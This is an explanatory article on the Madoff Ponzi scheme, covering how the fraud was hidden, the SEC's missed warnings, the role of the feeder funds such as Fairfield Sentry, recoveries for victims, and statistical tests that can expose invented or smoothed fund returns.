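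Madoff's reputation came from decades in the industry, including his time as chairman of NASDAQ, and his family had standing too. His brother Peter served as vice chairman of the board of governors at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and his sons and niece sat on industry committees. Peter was also the firm's chief compliance officer, responsible for making sure that Madoff obeyed the rules. Peter pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiracy and falsifying records.

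Money reached House 17 through what Dubinsky calls "closely guarded relationships", including those with feeder funds, which collected money from other investors. In early 2008 the firm told the SEC that it had 23 client accounts and $17.1 billion under management. It actually had far more accounts, and their statements showed a far larger total. Clients who felt lucky to be let in may have hesitated to annoy Madoff with questions.

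The supposed moves into Treasury bills also helped hide the fraud. House 17 claimed to sell its shares before the end of each year, so year-end statements showed government debt instead of a huge portfolio of shares. Treasury bills are safe and familiar, and managers do not have to list them on Form 13F. At the end of 2007, clients' statements showed $57 billion of Treasury bills, while House 5 owned $80 million.

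A serious audit should have exposed the fraud. Madoff's auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a three-person firm that had inherited the work from an accounting practice founded by Madoff's father-in-law. David Friehling and his wife had accounts with Madoff whose stated balance averaged at least $6.2 million. SEC rules treat an auditor as compromised if it has more than $500,000 with a brokerage client. Investigators found draft audit opinions on a House 17 employee's computer and boxes of the auditor's unused stationery at Madoff's firm. Friehling pleaded guilty in November 2009.

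Several other details should have seemed odd. Madoff's firm was famous for its technology, but House 17's clients had no online access to their accounts and received no electronic statements. Madoff charged them no advisory fee and claimed to earn only a commission of a few cents a share. Yet the firm reported almost no commission income to regulators until it registered as an investment adviser in August 2006, and then reported $103 million for the 2007 financial year.

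Madoff's control of custody did the most to protect the fraud. His firm chose the investments, claimed to carry out the trades and hold the securities, and sent out the statements, so a client who asked the custodian to confirm a holding was asking Madoff. Records at the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would have exposed the fraud at any time, but they covered the firm's account as a whole, and an ordinary client could not simply look them up.

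### The collapse and what investors recovered

The fraud nearly ran out of cash in late 2005. JPMorgan Chase lent the firm $95 million that November and another $50 million in January 2006, secured partly by a client's bonds. The firm repaid both loans in June 2006.

In 2008 clients asked for more money than House 17 had. The 703 account and its overnight deposits held $480 million at the end of September, and there were some Treasury bills elsewhere. Clients believed they had about $64 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Madoff victims get early holiday gift with $1.1M checks*. Federal agents arrested Madoff on December 11, 2008. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. In March 2014 a jury convicted five former employees, including the two programmers who had maintained House 17's software.

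The $64 billion was mostly profit that had never existed. *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* puts the amount taken from customers at about $20 billion. The trustee calculates each client's claim by subtracting withdrawals from deposits. Someone who deposited $1 million, withdrew $300,000 and had a final statement showing $3 million therefore has a claim for $700,000. Someone who deposited the same amount but withdrew $1.3 million has no claim, and the trustee may demand the extra $300,000 back.

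Much of the money came back this way. Saul Katz and related investors agreed to return $162 million, covering six years of false profits. Two Kingate feeder funds agreed to pay $860 million, and JPMorgan Chase $543 million. By August 21, 2026, the trustee had recovered or reached agreements to recover $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026). The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed brokers, pays the costs of the liquidation, so they do not come out of this money (SIPC, 2026). Feeder funds have had less success recovering payments themselves. Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal* reports that the US Supreme Court left in place a ruling that blocked $6 billion of their claims.

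The trustee's 17 distributions total 72.8% of each accepted claim. SIPC pays up to another $500,000 per claim, so accepted claims of up to about $1.84 million should have been repaid in full. A client with a $5 million claim would have received about $4.14 million.

The US Justice Department's separate Madoff Victim Fund used money the government had seized to pay victims, including people who had invested through feeder funds. It paid more than $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries, according to Sherwood News' *41,000 Bernie Madoff victims have now got 94% of their losses back*. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that these victims recovered an average of 93.71% of their proven losses.

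BakerHostetler, the trustee's law firm, puts payments to direct customers at $15.377 billion, including money from SIPC. The Victim Fund's payments bring the total to about $19.7 billion, an unusually good recovery for a Ponzi scheme. These payments only return what people put in. Some customers argued for years that they should also receive interest, but the Supreme Court refused to hear their appeal in October 2015. The trustee's latest distribution began in February 2026, more than 17 years after Madoff's arrest.

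## Why SEC examinations and outside warnings did not stop Madoff

An ordinary client could not look up Madoff's holdings at DTC, but the SEC could have asked for them at any time. Five days after Madoff's arrest, the SEC's chairman asked the agency's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, to find out why its staff had missed the fraud. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that six substantive complaints and two press articles should have made the SEC ask whether Madoff was trading at all.

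| Date | Source of the warning | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | Complaint about Avellino & Bienes | "100%" safe investments with high, very steady returns |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an options specialist | Impossible returns and options volumes |
| May 2001 | Articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* | Steady returns that nobody could copy |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Options volumes, no independent custodian |
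| April 2004 | Another investment firm's internal e-mails | Nobody could be on the other side of the options trades |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million | Secrecy, a suspected large fraud |
| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | A dead client's money mixed with the firm's, two sets of records |

These warnings were not all independent. Markopolos told the SEC in March 2001 that journalists at *MAR/Hedge* were already working from his files. But the hedge fund manager and the investment firm had studied Madoff on their own, and both also doubted the options trading.

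### The 1992 inquiry

The SEC suspected in 1992 that Avellino & Bienes was running a Ponzi scheme. Its staff learned that the firm placed all its customers' money with Madoff and claimed to have gone years without a loss. They made sure the customers got their money back but did not investigate Madoff. According to Kotz, they seem not to have considered that he might have repaid those customers with other clients' money.

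The SEC examined Madoff's firm in 1992, and the examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC). They got the records from Madoff instead of DTC, and his staff forged such records at least in later years. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general when the fraud was later investigated, thought there was an excellent chance that asking DTC directly would have exposed it 16 years before it collapsed.

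### Markopolos's options calculation

Harry Markopolos ran options strategies at Rampart, an investment firm that wanted to compete with Madoff. Around the end of 1999, colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, the split-strike conversion. He told a House committee that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it to his own satisfaction in less than four hours (*Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, 2009).

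Markopolos started by asking where Madoff's returns could have come from. Dividends on the S&P 100 were only 0.94% a year. If rising share prices had supplied the rest, the returns should have moved partly with the market. He expected a correlation with the S&P 500 of 0.3 to 0.6, where 1 means moving in perfect step and 0 means no relationship. The figure in a marketing document was 0.06.

One investor told Markopolos that Madoff had avoided losses by moving entirely into cash before the market fell, in July 1998 and again in December 1999. Treasury bills paid only about half a percent a month, so cash could have earned the 0.30% that Madoff reported for August 1998, when the S&P 500 dropped 14.58%, but not the 2.72% he reported for January 2000, when the index fell 5.09%.

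Then Markopolos compared the options the strategy needed with the options that existed. The marketing document described calls and puts that each matched the full value of the shares. His figures, in an exhibit from the SEC (2001), are for May 2, 2000, when the S&P 100 closed at 776.75. Since an option contract covers 100 times the index, each one could protect $77,675 of shares. A $3 billion portfolio therefore needed:

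$3,000,000,000 ÷ $77,675 = 38,622 calls, and as many puts

On that day, 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts on the index were outstanding on the exchange, across all expiry dates and strike prices. In his notes, Markopolos put the amount invested in the strategy at $3 billion to $7 billion or more, but in his covering e-mail he mentioned over $12 billion.

| Money in the strategy | Contracts needed of each type | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
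|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,622 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,119 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,490 | 150% | 126% |

Markopolos's claim that not enough options existed was too strong for his lower estimates, but even at $3 billion Madoff would have held about a third of the market. Other traders would have noticed such a large position and moved prices against it. Madoff also needed particular options, and his share of those would have been even higher. According to Markopolos's timeline, published by Regulatory Compliance Watch, an executive at the options exchange told him in September 2006 that several traders in these options also thought Madoff was a fraud.

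The gap between the money Madoff claimed to manage and the options available to hedge it had grown by late 2008. Kearns (2008) reported that the S&P 100 options then outstanding could have hedged about $3.25 billion under Madoff's stated strategy. His clients believed they had about $64 billion, nearly 20 times as much.

Madoff could still have claimed to buy his options privately from banks. Banks usually offset such trades on public exchanges, which would raise the same volume problem, but they could have used S&P 500 options, a market 58 times larger according to Kearns. Exchange volumes alone therefore did not quite prove that the trades were false. But any bank that sold Madoff options would have had a record of the sale. The finance professor Varma notes that Markopolos, in his 2005 complaint, asked the SEC to confirm the trades directly with the banks' trading and operations staff.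 Markopolos also argued that private trades on this scale would exceed banks' limits on dealings with any one firm.

Markopolos was less sure what Madoff was doing instead. He suggested that Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme or *front-running*, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit when those orders move the price. He calculated that front-running could earn 3 to 12 cents a share. He and his colleagues dropped this theory as their estimates of Madoff's assets grew, because front-running on that scale would have been obvious to the brokerage's customers. SEC examiners kept looking for it for years.

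### Two examinations at the same time

The hedge fund manager who complained in May 2003 worked for a fund of funds that the SEC knew and respected. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which consultants from FTI prepared, reports that the SEC's examination office in Washington did nothing about the complaint for more than six months. In December 2003 the office received another tip, about front-running, and opened an examination that dealt almost entirely with front-running.

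The examiners drafted a letter on December 17 asking the NASD, then the brokerage industry's self-regulator, for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, and later said that reviewing the data would have taken too long.

FTI made much the same request in 2009. Its consultants compared trades in 14 of the shares on statements for Kingate, one of Madoff's feeder funds, with the trades his firm had reported to the NASD for four days in March 2005. According to the statements, Kingate alone had traded more of every share on every day than the whole firm had reported. Unlike the examiners, FTI knew that the trades were false, but the examiners had already written a letter that would have produced similar data.

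In April 2004, SEC staff in New York found e-mails in which another investment firm's employees doubted Madoff's trades. The New York office then waited about eight months, largely for an examiner who knew about options to become free. When the examination began, Madoff told the team that he had stopped using options in January 2004. If true, this meant he no longer made the trades that the employees had called impossible, but it contradicted what the examiners had read about his strategy. They did not ask the feeder funds whether it was true. They also did not follow up when Madoff changed the number of his advisory clients from none to four and then to "closer to 15".

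Madoff also said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. In May 2005 the New York office asked Barclays for all trading by two of his feeder funds and by any account he controlled. Barclays replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account, but that the account showed no recent transactions. The reply was not conclusive, because Barclays added that one of its British affiliates did have a trading relationship with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate, and according to Kotz, the official who received the reply did not show it to the examiners.

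That same month the New York examiners learned about the Washington examination from Madoff, who told them he had already given the Washington team the information they wanted. Washington had not entered its examination in the SEC's tracking system. It sent New York its working papers on June 9, without a summary of what it had found or left unresolved. Both teams had noticed that Madoff's little-known investment business earned much more than his well-known brokerage, but neither treated this as a reason for concern.

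### The 2005–2007 investigation

Markopolos's third complaint, in October 2005, was called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". It ran to 19 single-spaced pages and gave 29 reasons for doubt, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*. On November 3, the SEC's Boston office passed the complaint to the New York enforcement staff, who asked the examination staff what they knew. An examination official replied that these were basically some of the same issues his staff had already investigated (e-mails of Sollazzo and Bachenheimer, 2005, in *Madoff Investment Securities*).

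The examiners doubted that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme before anyone had confirmed a single trade with an outside party. In e-mails among Lamore, Nee and Markopolos (2005), in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, one examiner admitted that talk of a Ponzi scheme had worried him at first. He felt much better after reading the complaint, which he called a "fishing expedition" by someone who wanted to make money. A colleague wrote that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely. The examination became a reason to doubt the allegation even though it had failed to test it.

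The SEC's enforcement staff opened an investigation but spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his feeder funds had told investors enough about him. The staff caught him in false statements but accepted his explanations. They also turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence.

SEC staff came close to uncovering the fraud several times. They asked the NASD whether Madoff had held options on a certain date and learned that he had not. This fitted his claim to have given up options, but House 17's records still listed them in October 2005. The staff did not pursue the discrepancy. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades, then decided not to send it.

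In May 2006 Madoff testified under oath and gave the staff the number of his firm's account at DTC. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call DTC the following Monday and had thought the scheme was finished. But the staff never used DTC's records to check his trading.

The SEC made Madoff register as an adviser in 2006, but its adviser examiners never examined him afterward. On November 20, 2007, the SEC told his lawyer in a two-sentence letter, *Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices*, that it did not intend to recommend any enforcement action.

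Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined his business. The examinations therefore helped him raise money. An investor who hears a similar claim should ask what the examiners checked, and with whom, because a firm can pass several examinations without anyone confirming that its assets exist.

### Why the staff believed him

Inexperience explains much of the examiners' failure to catch Madoff. Both examination teams came from groups that inspected brokers and had little practice in verifying investment returns or client balances. The SEC had other examiners who did this regularly, but neither team asked them for help. For much of the time, the teams worked without a branch chief, the manager who normally supervises examiners on site.

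The SEC's Washington examiners had drafted a request for the right data, and its New York examiners had written to Barclays, so ignorance can't fully explain why they missed the fraud. Both teams had defined their task too narrowly. An examiner looking for front-running checks whether a trade came before a customer's order, and can easily assume that the trade took place.

The staff were also reluctant to check Madoff's claims with other people. The Washington staff had a list of his institutional clients and may have avoided contacting them so as not to disrupt his business. One team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted his feeder funds. When Madoff was vague about how he carried out his trades, the New York examiners relied on what he told them. His standing in the industry probably encouraged this, although Kotz didn't measure how much it mattered.

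Kotz found no evidence that anyone who worked on the examinations or investigations had a financial or other improper connection to the Madoff family that influenced the work, or that senior officials had interfered. He looked at Eric Swanson, an SEC official who later married Madoff's niece Shana, and did not find that their relationship had affected the examinations.

Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung* defends Cheung, a branch chief in the 2005–2007 investigation, by pointing out that Madoff also deceived experienced investors and market professionals. But Kotz found that numerous private firms had turned Madoff down after basic checks, even though they had no legal power to demand his records. Markopolos relayed a second-hand story about one such investor in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an e-mail to the SEC reproduced in Markopolos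 (2009). The investor reportedly compared Madoff's trade tickets with the public record of options prices, found that none matched, and withdrew the money.

### Changes to tips and rewards

In August 2009 the SEC announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect, rank and track the hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals it receives each year. The examination office accepted all 37 of FTI's recommendations. Tips that staff had not assessed within 30 days would go to the office's director, as would tips that deserved an examination but had not led to one within 60 days. More than 300 examination staff were training as certified fraud examiners.

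Faster sorting would have helped with the complaints of 2003 and 2004, which sat untouched for months, but it would have done little for Markopolos's third complaint, which reached the right office within weeks and led to an investigation. FTI's recommendation that examiners verify a sample of trades with an outside party would have helped far more in that case. This check works even when examiners are inexperienced or inclined to believe the manager, provided they follow up on the reply.

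Markopolos noted in November 2005 that the SEC's bounty covered only insider trading. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress extended rewards to violations of securities law generally. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can now receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Such rewards may persuade an employee with direct knowledge to come forward, which nobody at House 17 did before the collapse. They also attract weak tips, which give examiners more reason to suspect a complainant's motives, as they suspected Markopolos's.

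## How feeder funds brought investors' money to Madoff

The Justice Department's fund paid many people who had never had an account with Madoff. They had invested through feeder funds.

The largest feeder fund was Fairfield Sentry, run by Fairfield Greenwich Group. The firm's founders were Walter Noel, a former private banker; Jeffrey Tucker, a former SEC enforcement lawyer; and Andrés Piedrahita. Tucker's father-in-law, a Madoff client, introduced Noel and Tucker to Madoff. They invested $1.5 million with him as a trial in 1989 and started Sentry the following year. The fund eventually reached $7.2 billion, with more than 95% of it at Madoff's firm, according to CNNMoney's *Investment firm charged in Madoff case* (2009).

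### The route to Madoff's account

Suppose a European saver asks a private bank to invest €1 million, and the bank buys shares in Fairfield Sigma, a fund for investors in euros. Ogier's *Fairfield Funds* (2010) explains that Sigma put all its assets into another fund, Sentry, which put about 95% of its own into Madoff's firm. About €950,000 of the saver's money therefore goes to Madoff. The saver's shares in Sigma and Sigma's shares in Sentry are genuine, and only the securities in Sentry's brokerage account are invented.

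Some investors used a feeder because they could not check a manager themselves. In Whittall's *Madoff fallout*, the head of a small Geneva investment firm says he chose Optimal, a fund business owned by the Spanish bank Santander, because of how thoroughly it claimed to check managers.

Whittall gives exposures of $6.9 billion for Sentry, $3.3 billion for the New York firm Tremont and €2.33 billion for Optimal. Press reports at the time put the Kingate funds at about $2.8 billion and Ascot, run by the New York financier Ezra Merkin, at about $1.8 billion. Figures like these generally come from the balances Madoff reported, so they include profits he invented.

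### One year's fees

Because Madoff took only commissions, the feeders were free to charge their investors what a hedge fund manager normally earns. In its last years Sentry took 1% of assets a year and 20% of profits. If it had $7 billion with Madoff and he reported a 10% gain, the year would look like this:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Reported profit | 700 |
| Management fee (1% of $7 billion) | 70 |
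| Performance fee (20% of the remaining $630 million) | 126 |
| Fairfield's total fees | 196 |
| Profit shown to investors | 504 |

The fees would come out of investors' own deposits, but at the end of the year the investors would believe they had gained $504 million.

Fairfield's fees for 2008 would have been around $135 million, according to court filings cited by Whittall. On the same terms and assets, those fees imply a reported gain of just under 6%. Fairfield's principals were on track for payouts of more than $117 million that year, according to The D&O Diary. Over its life, Sentry alone paid more than $800 million in fees, according to Picard's *Trustee's Responses to Defendants' Statement of Material Facts* (2026).

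A thorough check would have cost very little compared with these sums, but a bad result would have ended the income. Even asking questions carried some risk, because Madoff sometimes closed his business to new money and rationed what each feeder could add. In April 2004 Tucker told colleagues that Madoff had "lit into" him because a letter to Sentry's investors described the timing of trades.

The fee arrangement was a reason for suspicion. A manager with Madoff's apparent results could have kept most of that $196 million for himself. Amy Hirsch, an investment manager who served as the trustee's expert witness, also points out that someone paid by commission should want to trade as much as possible. Yet Madoff claimed to leave the market before the end of every year.

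### Three respected firms and one source of information

Sentry's custodian and administrator, both part of the Citco group, and its auditor, PwC, were well known. Citco calculated Sentry's net asset value from the trades Madoff's firm reported. It had no independent broker's records to check them against, because Madoff was both manager and broker.

Citco did not hold the securities either. At Fairfield's request, it had delegated that job to Madoff's firm, which became its *sub-custodian*. Within a year of becoming custodian in 1994, Citco asked Sentry to sign a waiver so that Citco would not be liable for losses caused by Madoff's firm. European rules later made such an arrangement much harder.

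One of Citco's internal auditors spent years asking whether Madoff had the assets and whether they existed, according to Picard (2026), in *Trustee's Memorandum of Law in Opposition*. In 2006 Citco insisted that Sentry's offering documents describe the custody arrangement accurately. It also wanted to resign as custodian, but stayed after Fairfield offered a large fee increase. Fairfield has said it told investors clearly that Madoff held substantially all of Sentry's assets, according to InvestmentNews' *Firm rejects Madoff charges by Massachusetts regulator*. That may be true of the later documents, but Picard says the earlier ones did not disclose that Citco was custodian in name only.

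PwC audited Sentry's accounts but not Madoff's firm, though it visited the firm twice. In December 2002 it went there for its audit of Kingate and compared some trades in Kingate's records with Madoff's records. Kingate's information had come from Madoff, so a match proved little. A Citco employee who was present reported that PwC had not carried out the tests he expected. In December 2004 PwC only interviewed Madoff. PwC wrote in its report on the visit that it had tested no controls and was not trying to detect fraud.

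An investor who saw the names Citco and PwC could easily think that two large firms had confirmed the assets. In *Learning the lessons of the Madoff scandal*, Butler notes that leading administrators served the feeder funds, but he blames poor due diligence. He chairs a fund administrator, so he has a reason to defend the profession. He also notes that the feeders already had separately managed accounts with Madoff, the arrangement many investors demanded after the fraud.

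In February 2008 Citco sent Fairfield its annual questionnaire for Madoff. It asked for the answers more than ten times and tried to get a direct contact at Madoff's firm. Its last request went out on December 8, three days before his arrest.

### What Fairfield said it had checked

The feeder funds advertised their checks on managers. Whittall found that Tremont promised "an in-depth review of all of the manager's business", and that Fairfield said it would review broker records to make sure all the securities existed. Lawyers for the trustee, Picard, have since questioned Fairfield's staff under oath and read their e-mails. The comparisons below come from Picard's brief, which argues one side of a lawsuit but relies largely on documents and testimony.

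| Subject | What Fairfield said | What its records or testimony showed |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | A consultant, Gil Berman, independently verified all activity and prices each month (2003) | Berman summarized Madoff's monthly statements |
| Options dealers | They included Merrill Lynch and Deutsche Bank (2005) | Tucker testified in 2009 that he had never known who they were |
| Madoff's auditor | A "boutique firm" that specialized in brokers (told to PwC, 2006) | Fairfield knew by 2005 that it had one employee and sales of $180,000 |
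| Existence of assets | Fairfield regularly traced holdings to DTC | Tucker described doing so once, for one share |

The filings by Picard, the trustee, are not quite consistent about Berman. The brief quotes Berman as saying that he did nothing with trading prices, but in a response to the defendants filed the same day, Picard accepts that Berman's reports identified whether trades fell within the day's price range. This check can expose a careless forgery, but a price within the range does not show that the trade took place.

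In June 2008 Berman warned Fairfield about options trades that did not fit Madoff's strategy and had produced extra profit. He urged it to get same-day trade confirmations, identify the options dealers and check that all the money was there. Picard says Fairfield did none of this. That is a little harsh, since in September Fairfield sent Madoff more than 40 questions, and on October 2 its executives met him to discuss his options dealers and how he kept clients' assets separate. But by then Fairfield had invested with him for 19 years, and it did not confirm his answers with anyone else.

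Fairfield's main evidence that the assets existed came from a visit Tucker said he made in May 2001, after the critical articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's*. According to Tucker, Madoff let him choose a stock from the trading records, and he picked AOL Time Warner. Madoff then showed him a computer screen, supposedly from DTC, listing the same number of shares as the records.

The trustee doubts that this happened. Madoff's building has no record of the visit, his calendar does not mention it, and he seems to have spent most of that month in Europe. House 17 is known to have forged DTC screens on paper, but only the accounts of Fairfield's staff suggest that it could fake one live. Even if Tucker's story is true, the visit was a poor check, because Madoff controlled everything Tucker saw. Tucker had never seen a DTC screen before, took no printout, and relied on his memory of trades from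 six months earlier.

### The defence that Madoff deceived the feeders too

Fairfield's managers say they believed Madoff was trading, and some evidence supports them. Tucker and his wife had $9 million in one of the firm's Madoff funds, and Noel and his family had at least $15 million in two of them, about $5 million of it added in late 2008. Picard replies that the fees more than made up for any losses on these investments.

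The internal e-mails are more persuasive evidence that Fairfield's staff did not know the trades were fictitious. In October 2003 Amit Vijayvergiya, later Fairfield's chief risk officer, calculated how much of a fall in Sentry's value came from its supposed Bank of America shares. In September 2008 a colleague wanted to know who Madoff's options dealers were "just for our comfort not to tell the clients". People who knew that no trades existed would have had little reason to write this to each other.

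Other evidence points the opposite way. Before Fairfield's staff spoke to the SEC in December 2005, Madoff held a call with two of them that began, "Obviously this call never took place." He told them not to mention options, and Picard says they followed his instructions. Fairfield's side says it told the SEC that it was talking to Madoff. There is strong evidence that Fairfield misdescribed its checks, which alone would have been reason enough for an investor to avoid its funds. The evidence that its managers knew Madoff was not trading at all is weaker.

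Massachusetts charged Fairfield with fraud in April 2009, alleging that it had misrepresented its due diligence. That September, the firm accepted a censure and agreed to repay investors in the state, without admitting or denying the allegations (Hamilton 2009, *Madoff Feeder Fund Settles Mass. Action*). The settlement was worth $8 million, and Fairfield said its terms also included dropping the fraud charges (InvestmentNews, *Fairfield Greenwich to pay $8M to clients burned by Madoff scam*).

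Whether the Madoff Trustee can recover far more money depends on what Fairfield's managers knew. Fairfield's funds and people connected with them withdrew more than $3.2 billion from Madoff in the six years before the collapse, according to a filing by the trustee. Bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover fraudulent payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, but a "safe harbor" protects many older payments made under securities contracts. In 2013 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a recipient loses this protection only if they actually knew the trading was fake, because a customer has no duty to investigate a broker. The trustee argues that Fairfield's managers may have had such a duty, because other people relied on them to check.

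A recipient who claims to have acted in good faith faces a stricter test. AlixPartners' *Vineet Sehgal* describes a $343 million case against a bank in which a federal appeals court held that the trustee need only show that the recipient knew of facts suspicious enough to make a reasonable person look further.

In August 2025 the same appeals court ruled that the safe harbor also prevented Sentry's liquidators from recovering money it had paid to departing investors, even those who allegedly knew or had reason to know that the fund's NAV was inflated, Octus reports. The US Supreme Court has since declined to hear the feeder funds' appeal, according to Law360. The Madoff trustee has separately pursued some of the same investors. One, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, has agreed to settle a claim that originally sought $300 million, according to the trustee's *Motion for Entry of Order Approving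 Settlement Agreement*.

The bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the trustee's case against Fairfield's managers, finding that his allegations would establish knowledge if proven. The managers then asked the court to decide part of the case without a trial. The trustee's lawyers were still filing evidence against that request in March 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Supplemental Declaration of Erika K. Thomas*).

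### Allocators who declined

Aksia, a firm that advises institutions on hedge funds, told its clients in 2007 not to invest in Madoff's feeders, and explained why in a letter on the day of his arrest. The feeders had recognized administrators and auditors, but Madoff's firm held almost all the assets, so Aksia investigated that firm's auditor. It found that the auditor had a 13-by-18-foot office and three employees, including a secretary and a 78-year-old who lived in Florida.

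Aksia also estimated that the feeders had $13 billion in total and doubted that the S&P 100 options market could handle that much. It found it strange that Madoff's firm, which was known for its technology, sent out paper trade tickets. The chief executive of SwissAnalytics, a Zurich firm that checks hedge funds, told Whittall that his firm had tried to copy Madoff's strategy and found the average return of 11% nearly impossible to reach.

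Fairfield also knew about the tiny auditor and the custody arrangement, and it had far better access to Madoff than Aksia did. But Aksia's clients paid it for advice, so unlike Fairfield, it could tell them to stay away without losing a share of Madoff's reported profits. Aksia also didn't need Madoff's help to visit his auditor or look up the size of the options market.

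## Testing reported returns for signs of fabrication

Every investor in Fairfield Sentry had the fund's monthly returns. An analyst can use little more than a spreadsheet to check such figures for signs that somebody invented or smoothed them. The tests can't prove fraud, because honest funds fail them too, but they can help an allocator decide which questions to ask.

Sentry reported returns for 215 months, from December 1990 to October 2008. It reported gains in 198 of them, and its worst monthly loss was 0.64%, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*. Bernard and Boyle (2009) calculated in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* that $100 invested at the start would have grown to $604, compared with $433 in the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested.

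They also calculated the fund's *volatility*, which measures how widely returns vary around their average, and its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility. The last column below shows their simulation of Madoff's claimed strategy. The index's Sharpe ratio is calculated from their other figures.

| | Fairfield Sentry | S&P 500 | Simulated split-strike |
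|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 10.59% | 9.64% | 11.68% |
| Annual volatility | 2.45% | 14.28% | 10.72% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.47 | about 0.35 | 0.66 |

Sentry's average return was unremarkable, but its volatility was about a sixth of the market's. That low volatility explains most of why Sentry had so few losing months. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with Sentry's average and volatility should lose money in about 25 of 215 months, not far from the 17 in which Sentry made no gain. On the same assumption, a fund with the simulated strategy's average and volatility should lose money in about 80.

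### What a split-strike strategy could have earned

Bernard and Boyle simulated a strategy of holding the S&P 500 and, each month, buying a one-month put option 5% below the index and selling a call option 5% above it. They ignored trading costs and priced both options from the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. These assumptions favored the strategy, which earned slightly more than Sentry but with more than four times the volatility.

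The next calculation used more realistic option prices. Investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so buying puts costs more, and selling calls brings in less, than if both were priced at the same volatility. The average implied volatility was 20.34% for the puts and 14.92% for the calls. This difference cut the strategy's return by about five percentage points a year, to less than the index earned.

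Markopolos was suspicious partly because Madoff's correlation with the S&P 500 seemed to be only 0.06. Bernard and Boyle instead treat that figure as the *beta*, the percentage by which a fund tends to move when the market moves 1%, and put the correlation at 0.3. The two figures fit together, because beta equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the volatilities:

0.3 × 2.45 ÷ 14.28 = 0.05

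A correlation of 0.3 is at the bottom of the range Markopolos thought reasonable. In Bernard and Boyle's theoretical model, however, the strategy's correlation with the index never falls below 0.73, and its Sharpe ratio stays between 0.24 and 0.31. They conclude that Madoff's returns were theoretically impossible. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because both the model and the simulation assume the investor is always in the market, while Madoff claimed to move in and out. The analysis does confirm that the options alone could not have produced Sentry's returns. Bernard and Boyle also describe another team's work, which could match his results only by adding 8.5% a year for exceptional stock-picking, and a manager with that skill would have had little need for so much protection against losses.

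Riskdata, which sells risk software, simulated the strategy with different strike prices, maturities and renewal frequencies for the options. At best, the simulated strategy matched the performance of the S&P 100, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*. Riskdata also looked for other share-trading hedge funds with a similar risk profile, and most of those it found were Madoff's own funds or feeders, Euromoney's *Risk management* reports. An allocator can run the same comparison. Other managers should be able to earn similar returns from a strategy that uses only large shares and listed options, so it is odd if none does.

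A more sophisticated performance measure might not have helped. A group of finance professors had designed one to resist manipulation, such as selling options to improve a Sharpe ratio, and Bernard and Boyle applied it to Sentry. By this measure, Sentry was worth about 6% a year more than the risk-free rate, even to an extremely cautious investor. Such measures assume that the returns are real, so invented returns that never fall much will score very well.

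### Smoothed returns

Many funds report less volatility than they have. If a fund owns private loans that it revalues slowly, a sharp fall in their value in June may be spread over several months of reported returns. This produces *serial correlation*, meaning that one month's return helps predict the next. Analysts measure it by calculating the correlation between each month's return and the previous month's.

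Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) proposed the standard model of this effect. It treats each reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in that month and the two before it:

Reported return = θ₀ × this month's true return + θ₁ × last month's + θ₂ × the month before's

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fund truly loses 10% in June and nothing afterward. It reports losses of 6% in June, 3% in July and 1% in August. Its average return hardly changes, but its volatility does:

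Reported volatility = true volatility × √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = true volatility × 0.68

A true volatility of 10% appears as 6.8% in the reported returns, and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 appears as 0.74. If the true returns are independent, the reported ones have a serial correlation of 0.46. An analyst finds the weights that best fit the reported returns and uses them to estimate the true volatility.

*A Unified Detection Pipeline Framework* (Osterrieder, 2025) gives 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical serial correlation for assets that rarely trade. That range is therefore normal for a private loan fund but needs explaining in a fund that claims to own large listed shares, which have a new price every day. The test is unreliable on short records, because a fund with no true serial correlation can easily show 0.2 by chance over 60 months.

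A manager may also smooth only the bad months. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) recommends checking whether a fund reports gains at once but losses late, a pattern that slow pricing alone shouldn't cause.

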